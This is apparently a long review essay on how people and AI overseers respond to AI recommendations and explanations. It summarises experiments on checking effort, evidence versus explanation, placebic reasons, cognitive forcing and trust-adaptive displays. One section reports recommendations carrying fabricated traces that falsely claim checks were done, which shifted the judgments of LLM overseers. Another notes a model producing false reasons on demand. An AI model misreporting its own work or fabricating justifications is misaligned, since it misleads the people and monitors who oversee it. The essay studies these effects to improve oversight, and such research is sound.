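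Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people a bonus for each hard maze they got right, one cent in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. Consistent with the rule, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check would earn an average of 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Some of the overreliance in online experiments may therefore reflect low pay. At work, the operator often makes the effort while a patient or an applicant bears the loss from an error, so telling the operator that the stakes are high may not add much to her incentive to check.

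In another experiment, people could give up some of their pay to see the AI's explanation. The 38 who tried both highlighted paths and written explanations on medium mazes gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted paths, a difference of just under two cents a maze.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that, up to a point, well-calibrated workers will respond to a more accurate AI by checking less, and will miss as many errors as before. Suppose each extra minute of checking finds the same share of the remaining errors. A worker stops when the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute. With a more accurate AI, she reaches that point sooner, but the remaining risk is the same. Making the output easier to check should reduce both missed errors and total time. However, the paper's own tests covered other predictions and used AI reviewers.

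Checking may also have a benefit that isn't included in the rule. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as errors become rare, occasional checks matter less for catching them and more for preventing complacency.

### Reading the evidence or reading the explanation

An operator can often check an AI's answer against the underlying evidence instead of an explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared these two approaches with 162 online participants. Each participant judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only a language model's explanation. The times are for correct judgments, and the other figures are rough estimates from the group averages.

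| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 81% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 40% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

People were fastest with the explanation but caught about half as many errors. They were similarly able to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) in all three groups, but were much more reluctant to reject answers (c) with the explanation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, ranging from 80.8% with the explanation to 85.7% with the full article.

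The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage in one way, because the people who read them couldn't look at the article. Irons and colleagues also told these readers that a different AI would check each answer, but had actually instructed the model to justify it. Even so, the model explained why some of the wrong answers were wrong.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 online participants access to the evidence and recorded its use separately from use of the AI's explanation. Each participant assessed eight fact-checking claims. They saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. The AI was right on half the claims. Participants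 chose whether to use its verdict or do more research, then reported what they had based that decision on.

Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions. They reported using the explanation in 51.8% of decisions overall, and in about 60% in the two groups that received real explanations. Only three people never opened a document. In the earlier study by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened a source, but those sources were links to other websites. Here the evidence was in the same window, which presumably made people more willing to read it.

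People who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the AI's certainty. But the people who saw explanations didn't rely on the AI significantly more than those who saw none.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
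|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

We estimate from these averages that d′ is about 1.0 in every group. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people could compare the two, and some said a mismatch had alerted them to an error. This may be why the explanations did less harm than those in the study by Irons and colleagues, but the tasks and decisions also differed. Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the evidence itself helped.

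The figures also depend on how the researchers set up the task. In pilot sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. With the original question, people might have used the explanations even less.

People who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and they don't show whether trust made people use the evidence less or using the evidence made them trust the AI less.

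### Can a language model write explanations that expose its errors?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how well a model's explanations help a reader judge its answers. They divide the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the explanation. The score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation, averaged across the four groups, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the groups count equally, a reader can't score well just by accepting every answer from an accurate model.

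Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because readers found their errors harder to spot. Training on human preferences seemed to contribute. Before one small model had this training, readers who saw its explanations recognised 71.7% of the arithmetic errors they would otherwise have missed. After the training, they recognised 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made explanations of wrong answers more fluent and removed cues that might have revealed the errors.

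Simplifying the explanations' language lowered the score for school arithmetic by 0.06 to 0.08, perhaps because it removed steps a reader could have checked. Making the model sound less certain when its confidence was low hardly helped, because its confidence poorly predicted whether it was wrong.

Adding outside information worked better. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues rewrote each explanation to point out disagreements with other attempts at the same problem, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, for a gain of 0.03 to 0.09.

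The readers in these tests were language models. In a study with people, 19 students judged mathematical answers correctly 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The students could apparently work out many of the answers themselves, so the explanations had little to add. The students' judgments agreed moderately well with those of the language models, but the study was too small to show that the improved explanations would help people.

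The fact-checking method has the same weakness as the line that turned blue. If a stronger model has already found the false claim, the system could correct the answer before anyone sees it. Comparing several attempts leaves more for a person to do. When two attempts disagree, at least one is wrong, and the person has to work out which.

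## How much can a single sentence convey?

In the hotel-review example, the only reason the moderator sees for removing the review is its lack of detail. A single sentence usually leaves out other facts that could affect whether she should accept the recommendation. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usually missing | What a longer text might have added |
|---|---|
| Reasons against | The reviewer's account is six years old and has posted 40 other reviews. |
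| The runner-up option | The system came close to recommending that the site keep the review and ask for proof of a booking. |
| Uncertainty | About 60% of reviews with a score like this one turn out to be fake. |
| The source of the facts | The reason comes from an automatic summary, not the full review. |
| What the AI could not see | The system has no access to the hotel's booking records. |

Any of these could change what she does. If she knew the reason came from a summary, for example, she might open the full review. She could also ask for more information, but Kim and colleagues found that people who got an explanation with an AI's answer were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

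A designer can fit one or two of the missing items into a sentence. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one option over another ("Remove it rather than hold it, because..."), so it includes the runner-up. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested such explanations for software agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations led to higher trust in a trustworthy system, while full explanations led to lower trust than no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. But the designer has to guess which alternative the person has in mind, and the trust results don't show whether people would catch the system's mistakes.

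### How far should a sentence change someone's mind?

A sentence is evidence for a recommendation only if it would appear more often with right recommendations than with wrong ones. Its length doesn't matter. The rule is

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right recommendations with such a sentence ÷ share of wrong recommendations with such a sentence)

In an invented example, the moderator expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI gives a plausible sentence for 95% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones, because it can nearly always find a reason that fits the recommendation. A plausible sentence is about 1.06 times as likely with a right recommendation as with a wrong one, so reading one should raise her odds only to about 4.2 to 1, or 81%.

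Now suppose each sentence states a fact she can check, and the fact holds for 95% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. Her confidence in a recommendation should rise to about 90% if the fact holds and fall to 25% if it doesn't. The table shows what happens over 100 recommendations.

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence sounds plausible | 76 | 18 | 81% |
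| The sentence sounds implausible | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| The fact holds | 76 | 8 | 90% |
| The fact does not hold | 4 | 12 | 25% |

If she rejects every recommendation whose stated fact is false, she catches 12 of the 20 errors but also rejects 4 correct recommendations. If she instead rejects every recommendation with an implausible sentence, she catches only 2 errors and still rejects 4 correct recommendations, so she would do better to accept every recommendation.

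Adding more plausible sentences would help very little. It would take 16 independent ones to raise her confidence as much as one fact she has checked. Sentences that one AI writes to defend one answer are not independent, so even 16 would probably fall short.

These figures assume that she makes the check and that the AI rarely gives a false reason for a right recommendation. If 20% of right recommendations, rather than 5%, came with a false reason, the AI would still have a 57% chance of being right after a failed check.

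A fact can also be easy to check and still be weak evidence. The moderator can quickly confirm that a review gives no details of the stay, but many genuine reviews give none either.

### Does any reason persuade people?

By this rule, an empty reason should change nothing. A well-known experiment is often cited as evidence that people accept empty reasons anyway. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. An experimenter asked to go first and gave either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

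| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but made no difference for big ones. Popular accounts often leave out the second result, a criticism made in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog. The evidence for small favours is also thin: 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 given no reason. Across both kinds of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason and 50% agreed when given the empty one, a difference barely larger than its standard error. One of the two experimenters also knew what result the researchers expected.

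Folkes used the same set-up with different reasons in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first of four studies, with 82 people, fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". This suggests that they paid attention to the reason given. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, didn't reproduce the 1978 result, although they weren't exact repeats. According to the blog post, Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than saying that any reason will do.

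Eiband, Buschek and colleagues later tested this idea in software. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), they asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. In the scenario, she disliked salad, but the app recommended it for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The explanation of the recommended meals was a single sentence, 26 words long in the empty version and 35 in the real one (in English translation).

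Nobody chose the salad when they saw no explanation, while four out of ten people chose it with either the empty explanation or the real one. The median rating of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3 with no explanation, 4 with the empty one and 5 with the real one.

With only ten people in each group, the difference in meal choices could be due to chance. The "empty" sentence also contained a promise that the recommended meal would bring the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

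People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) tested explanations from a chess tutor. People were about equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, but those who got the useful ones scored higher on chess puzzles. Empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation.

In other experiments, poor explanations made people less likely to follow an AI or led them to underestimate it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw bogus explanations than when they saw none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations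 made little sense to humans. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and people distrusted a bad classifier whatever explanation it gave.

So empty reasons don't reliably persuade people. They may work best when they sound relevant and the person has little at stake. This is a concern because language models are good at writing sentences that sound relevant. Accepting a recommendation also takes almost no effort, so it may be closer to granting a small favour than a big one.

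### Do longer texts help more?

The closest test of a single sentence comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In one of their experiments, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The model's text was one of three lengths:

- a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model
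- a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, which is about one sentence
- a bare statement of about 9 words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in the answer when they saw a short explanation than when they saw the bare statement, and a long explanation made them more confident still. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.57 with the bare statement and 0.54 with the long explanation. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

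The way the researchers produced these texts may help explain the result. They told the models how sure to sound, and the models wrote reasons to match. When told to sound sure of its answer to a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote that collisions conserve velocity. The answer was right, but the reason was false, because collisions conserve momentum. When told to sound unsure of the same answer, it wrote that the two carts in the question might have different velocities. A model that can give reasons for being either sure or unsure on request will produce a plausible sentence for almost any answer.

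Stating uncertainty took only a few words, and people were much less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This was a reanalysis of the same responses. The warning didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, probably because they didn't know enough to use it. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

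Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when people know something the AI doesn't. They had 752 people act as hiring managers. The participants and the AI had the same ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For the first 20 candidates, both had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

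People made their own decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. One group saw no reasoning, one saw brief reasoning (about 60 words in three sentences), and one saw extensive reasoning (about 175 words). The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more accurate people were once they had the extra rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person knows more | Accuracy gained |
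|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

When people knew more than the AI, brief reasoning of 60 words raised agreement by four percentage points. Reasoning nearly three times as long raised it by only another 0.4 points, which was not a significant difference. The experiment didn't include a one-sentence version, so it can't show whether 20 words would have had the same effect.

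Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. That is strong wording for a modest effect, since all the groups relied on the AI less and became much more accurate once they had the extra rating. The reasoning had also slightly improved people's decisions on the first 20 candidates, which left them less room to improve and may explain some of the difference in accuracy gains.

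The experiment does illustrate a problem that more text can't solve. In one example, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate because the employer had turned down someone with a better education and the same experience. People could confirm this reason was true by checking the past decisions. But it had nothing to do with personality fit, so checking it would not reveal that the candidate's excellent fit should have changed the decision.

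### When another AI reads the explanation

Some organisations use one language model to check another's work, and these automated overseers may respond to explanations differently from people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers and no people. The models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, and always had the customer review that would expose an error. Some recommendations came with a procedural trace, a list of the steps the AI had supposedly taken. The traces had four, seven or eight steps, and the longest included a claim that the AI had double-checked a requirement, even when the recommendation violated it.

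The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors with every trace. But when the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, longer traces led the overseers to reject more correct recommendations.

| Trace | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Seven steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
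| Eight steps | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers' sensitivity (d′) changed little, but their criterion (c) shifted so that they were more inclined to reject. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the shift, because the eight-step trace led to no more false rejections than the seven-step one. The researchers think detailed claims that checks had been done made the overseers demand more proof.

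In about 60% of the false rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels eliminated that reason and greatly reduced false rejections. Even with labels, three of the five models rejected more correct recommendations when the trace was more detailed, while the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, barely changed.

Unlike the models, the hiring managers in Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment agreed more when they saw reasoning. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the difference in results is a reason not to assume that models respond to explanations as people do.

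That also limits what we can learn from *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without explanations of up to 200 words. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' confidence, and an explanation written for a different forecast raised it about as much as the right one. In the first task, however, most of the rise came from the numbers behind the explanation. Adding the text raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant.

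### What would a longer text fix?

A single sentence can convey uncertainty in a few words, but it takes a longer text to fit in the reasons against a recommendation, the runner-up option and the source of each fact. The operator also has to know how to use the extra detail. In the convoy experiments, people accepted more wrong suggestions when a short notice gave the age of the information as well as the reason. People may also prefer longer texts for reasons unrelated to catching errors, as they did with the fuller explanations of game moves in Frogger.

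Other limits apply to explanations of any length. They can misstate the model's reasons, and they can't include facts the model never had. If an explanation only defends the model's answer, making it longer just adds more arguments for the same side. A designer can add a note about what information the system lacks, but the hiring experiment suggests that this offers only partial protection. The researchers had told people exactly what information the AI lacked, and showing them its reasoning still made them agree with it more often.

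One sentence is enough when a single fact nearly settles the case and the operator can check that fact without relying on the AI. Suppose an AI recommends refusing an invoice because "it duplicates invoice 4471, which you paid on 3 March." A clerk can open invoice 4471 and compare the two in less than a minute. If they match, further reasons would add little, and if they don't, the recommendation has no support left. "This supplier's billing pattern is unusual" is just as short, but the clerk would have to study the supplier's history to check it, and might still not know whether to pay.

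The certainty needed also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the invented example, the recommendations that passed the check were right 9.5 times as often as they were wrong. Those odds are probably good enough for removing a hotel review, but they may not be for approving a drug dose. A doctor with the same odds should examine the case itself, even after confirming that the sentence is true.

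## Which changes to the display reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions?

Besides rewording an explanation, designers can delay it, put an opposing argument next to it, leave out the recommendation, or require the operator to do something before accepting a suggestion. Several of these changes have made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but only some have helped people choose which suggestions to reject. The best result so far came from making people write down a reason for each decision. Letting people question the AI in conversation increased overreliance.

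### Making people think first

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is anything that interrupts someone making a quick decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI recommendations. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

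Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and pick a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI with 75% accuracy suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, which people could see on the plate. Two ordinary displays showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

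- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

When the AI was wrong, people picked its wrong ingredient 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time with the ordinary displays. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs and 8% of the time with the ordinary displays. But people who worked without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

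Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. These figures imply that people accepted slightly fewer right suggestions with forcing, about 67% instead of 72%. If those rates held, forcing would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which of clicking, answering first or waiting works best.

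Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between the designs that work and the designs people like. Their evidence comes mainly from correlations: people who liked and trusted their display more did worse when the AI was wrong. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they found the task no harder, and the differences in trust and liking were not significant.

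The researchers also warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true of the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient the AI had missed, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

Writing a justification takes more effort than clicking or waiting. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this requirement in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it. The researchers had designed four of the eight to be flawed. One cited an invented or misused theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one gave a wrong account of what the results would mean, and one proposed the wrong structure for a proposal.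 One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, but this difference was not significant. Calculated from these averages, c (students' reluctance to reject) fell only from 0.6 to 0.4, while d′ (how well they told flawed suggestions from sound ones) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, a larger improvement than most display changes have produced.

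Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately and gave written reasons, 16% accepted all eight. The figure was 31% among students who had to decide separately but gave no reasons, and 32% in a third group that could accept the whole list at once. The extra clicks therefore don't explain the lower rate among students who gave reasons.

The reasons students gave were often superficial. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some repeated the same words for several suggestions. They also rejected bad suggestions for poor reasons. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory said it might be false, while 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their hypothesis or contradicted it. They might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

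Writing may have helped just by slowing students down. Being asked for a reason may also have made them suspect that some suggestions were bad, although suspicion alone would probably have made them reject more sound suggestions too. Tao and colleagues studied only one ungraded exercise and didn't check whether the final proposals were better. Half the suggestions in the exercise were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce.

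### Showing the other side

A designer can show operators an objection to the model's suggestion instead of making them look for one. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, compare the operator to a judge who has heard only one side of a case. They asked 178 people to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake, with the help of a model that was wrong about eight of them. One group saw the model's prediction with the words that supported it highlighted. Another group also saw a second model's opposite prediction, with the words that supported that prediction highlighted.

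People who saw the dissenting model accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions. But they also agreed with the main model less overall, trusted it less, and were not significantly more accurate. If accuracy stayed the same, they must have rejected one more right prediction for every extra error they caught. The stable accuracy shows only that these gains and losses roughly cancelled out, though Reingold and colleagues treat it as evidence that people weren't merely rejecting more right predictions.

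The choice of reviews made this likely, because the researchers used only those on which the two models disagreed. A dissent therefore appeared next to every prediction and gave no clue about which ones were wrong.

In normal use, disagreement between the models would be rarer and more informative. When the researchers compared similar models without human participants, the models disagreed on about 9% of reviews. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the main model was wrong on 40% to 55% of those reviews, compared with 12% of all reviews. Showing a second opinion only when the models disagreed could direct operators to the reviews where the main model is more likely to be wrong, but the experiment with people didn't test that.

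One model's arguments for and against its own answer may be less effective at making people object than disagreement from a second model. Another group saw which words the main model counted for and against its prediction, and accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw a second model disagree. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides made people more willing to disagree with its answer, but hardly better at judging when to do so.

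### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more radical change called evaluative AI. The operator considers a possible answer, and the system supplies evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending anything. The moderator from the earlier example could ask about "fake" and see the evidence for and against it, instead of being shown "Remove as fake".

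One way to measure such evidence is its weight:

weight of evidence = log(share of fake reviews with this feature ÷ share of genuine reviews with it)

A positive weight is evidence that a review is fake, and a negative weight is evidence that it is genuine. In the earlier example, missing details were 1.4 times as likely in a fake review as in a genuine one, so their weight is log(1.4), or 0.34. If the reviewer also has an old account with many reviews, which is true of 10% of fake reviews and 40% of genuine ones, that fact has a weight of log(0.25), or −1.39. Assuming even starting odds and that the two facts are independent, the account history lowers the chance that the review is fake from 58% to 26%.

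Weighing evidence takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It presents evaluative AI as a better fit for experts who have time and face serious consequences, as in medicine or law. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions made at scale, which probably include a moderator's decisions on a queue of hotel reviews.

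Miller has since worked on two tests of the idea, with different results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when shown weights of evidence than when shown a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less, but underreliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation.

In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than the other groups and no better at telling whether a theme was present. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

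Benk and Miller attribute the benefit to the threshold, c, which measures how much evidence people need before they report a theme. For people who explored the evidence, c was only 0.09 lower than for people working alone, which is not a significant difference. A recommendation by itself lowered c by 0.19. But each of these shifts has a standard error of about 0.06, so it isn't clear that the two displays differ. People working alone also needed a lot of evidence before they reported a theme, so a slightly lower threshold isn't necessarily worse.

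Another group in the same experiment saw a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations. Their c was 0.21 lower than that of people working alone, about the same drop as for people who saw only the recommendation. Adding alternatives may therefore do little once people have seen the AI's answer.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people study information more closely without a recommendation. In the study, 142 students supervising uncrewed vehicles chose between two vehicles on each of 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. Some students saw only the basic facts, while others also saw the system's scores for each vehicle, with or without the calculations behind them. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

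Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Their correct decisions were also about a second faster with a recommendation, and they reported the same workload. Those who saw scores had to say whether the system's information contained an error. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. That difference is statistically significant and supports the idea that people checked more closely without a recommendation, but it amounts to less than one mission in 60.

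The extra information improved students' choices only when it came with a recommendation, although its effect was not significantly different without one. Overall accuracy combines missions where the recommendation was right with those where it was wrong. Removing the recommendation may have prevented some bad choices when it was wrong while causing more mistakes when it was right. In this task, at least, closer checking did not make up for losing advice that was usually good.

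### Changing the display with the operator's trust

The same explanation might help someone who trusts the AI too little and harm someone who trusts it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore changed the display according to how much people trusted the AI at that moment. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

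Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected its right diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust fell below 5, the system added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The supporting text made people reject fewer right answers, and the opposing text made them accept fewer wrong ones. Both improved accuracy at those moments.

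Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the approach with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. The table covers science questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | Ordinary display | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

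Across these moments of low and high trust, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points with the ordinary display and by 31.8 points with the adapted one. The adapted display therefore did more than raise or lower acceptance of all answers alike.

Showing these explanations all the time was less effective. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation. The researchers suspect that people who saw explanations every time saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

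Making people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer did not help people accept more right answers. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra thinking.

The main obstacle is finding out how much someone trusts the AI. The researchers asked after every problem, which would annoy most people at work. They also tried to estimate trust from the AI's record and people's answers, but the best of five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and none detected low or high trust reliably. People in the experiment also learned at once whether the AI had been right, which many operators never do. High trust isn't always a mistake, because an operator with an excellent AI should trust it.

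The AI's own confidence is easier for a system to measure, but displaying it may not be enough to help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, labels that warned of lower confidence made people reject more of both the right and the wrong plans.

### Letting people question the system

Conversation seems like a natural way to supplement a short explanation, because operators can ask about whatever it left out. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. They decided alone, saw advice from an AI that was 70% accurate, and then decided again.

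One group saw no explanation. Another could browse a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which details mattered most and what change would reverse the AI's decision. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chat, which for one group also compared the AI's reasons with the person's own. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which used the same five explanation tools.

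| Explanation | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy | Minutes in study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer, and this effect was significantly stronger with the GPT-4 assistant than with the dashboard. Only the plain scripted chat made people significantly more likely to switch to right advice. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though people with the assistant spent nearly three times as long in the study as people with no explanation.

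The absolute figures need some caution because they seem inconsistent. They imply that people shown no explanation switched 35% of the time when the AI was right and 43% when it was wrong, but the reported overall switching rate is 31%, lower than either. The averages may include zeros for people who never faced one of these situations. That could make people look less able to keep their right answers than they were, and it could affect some groups more than others.

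He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The people who used the GPT-4 assistant were the worst at naming the details that most affected the AI's recommendations. But the experiment didn't measure the illusion directly, and fluent answers may have persuaded people in other ways.

Miller's proposal inspired the chat about people's own reasons, but the chat still began with a recommendation, so its failure is weak evidence against giving people evidence without a recommendation. It does suggest that inviting people to reflect on their reasons is less effective than requiring them to write their reasons down, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

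### Better judgment or more rejections?

The table compares each design with the nearest alternative in its own experiment. Cognitive forcing and dissent are compared with an ordinary explanation, and written reasons with separate decisions without reasons. The two designs that removed the recommendation are compared with showing one, the trust-adapted display with an unchanging display, and the GPT-4 assistant with no explanation.

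| Change to the display | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions accepted | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Fewer | Probably slightly fewer | A click, an extra answer or a 30-second wait |
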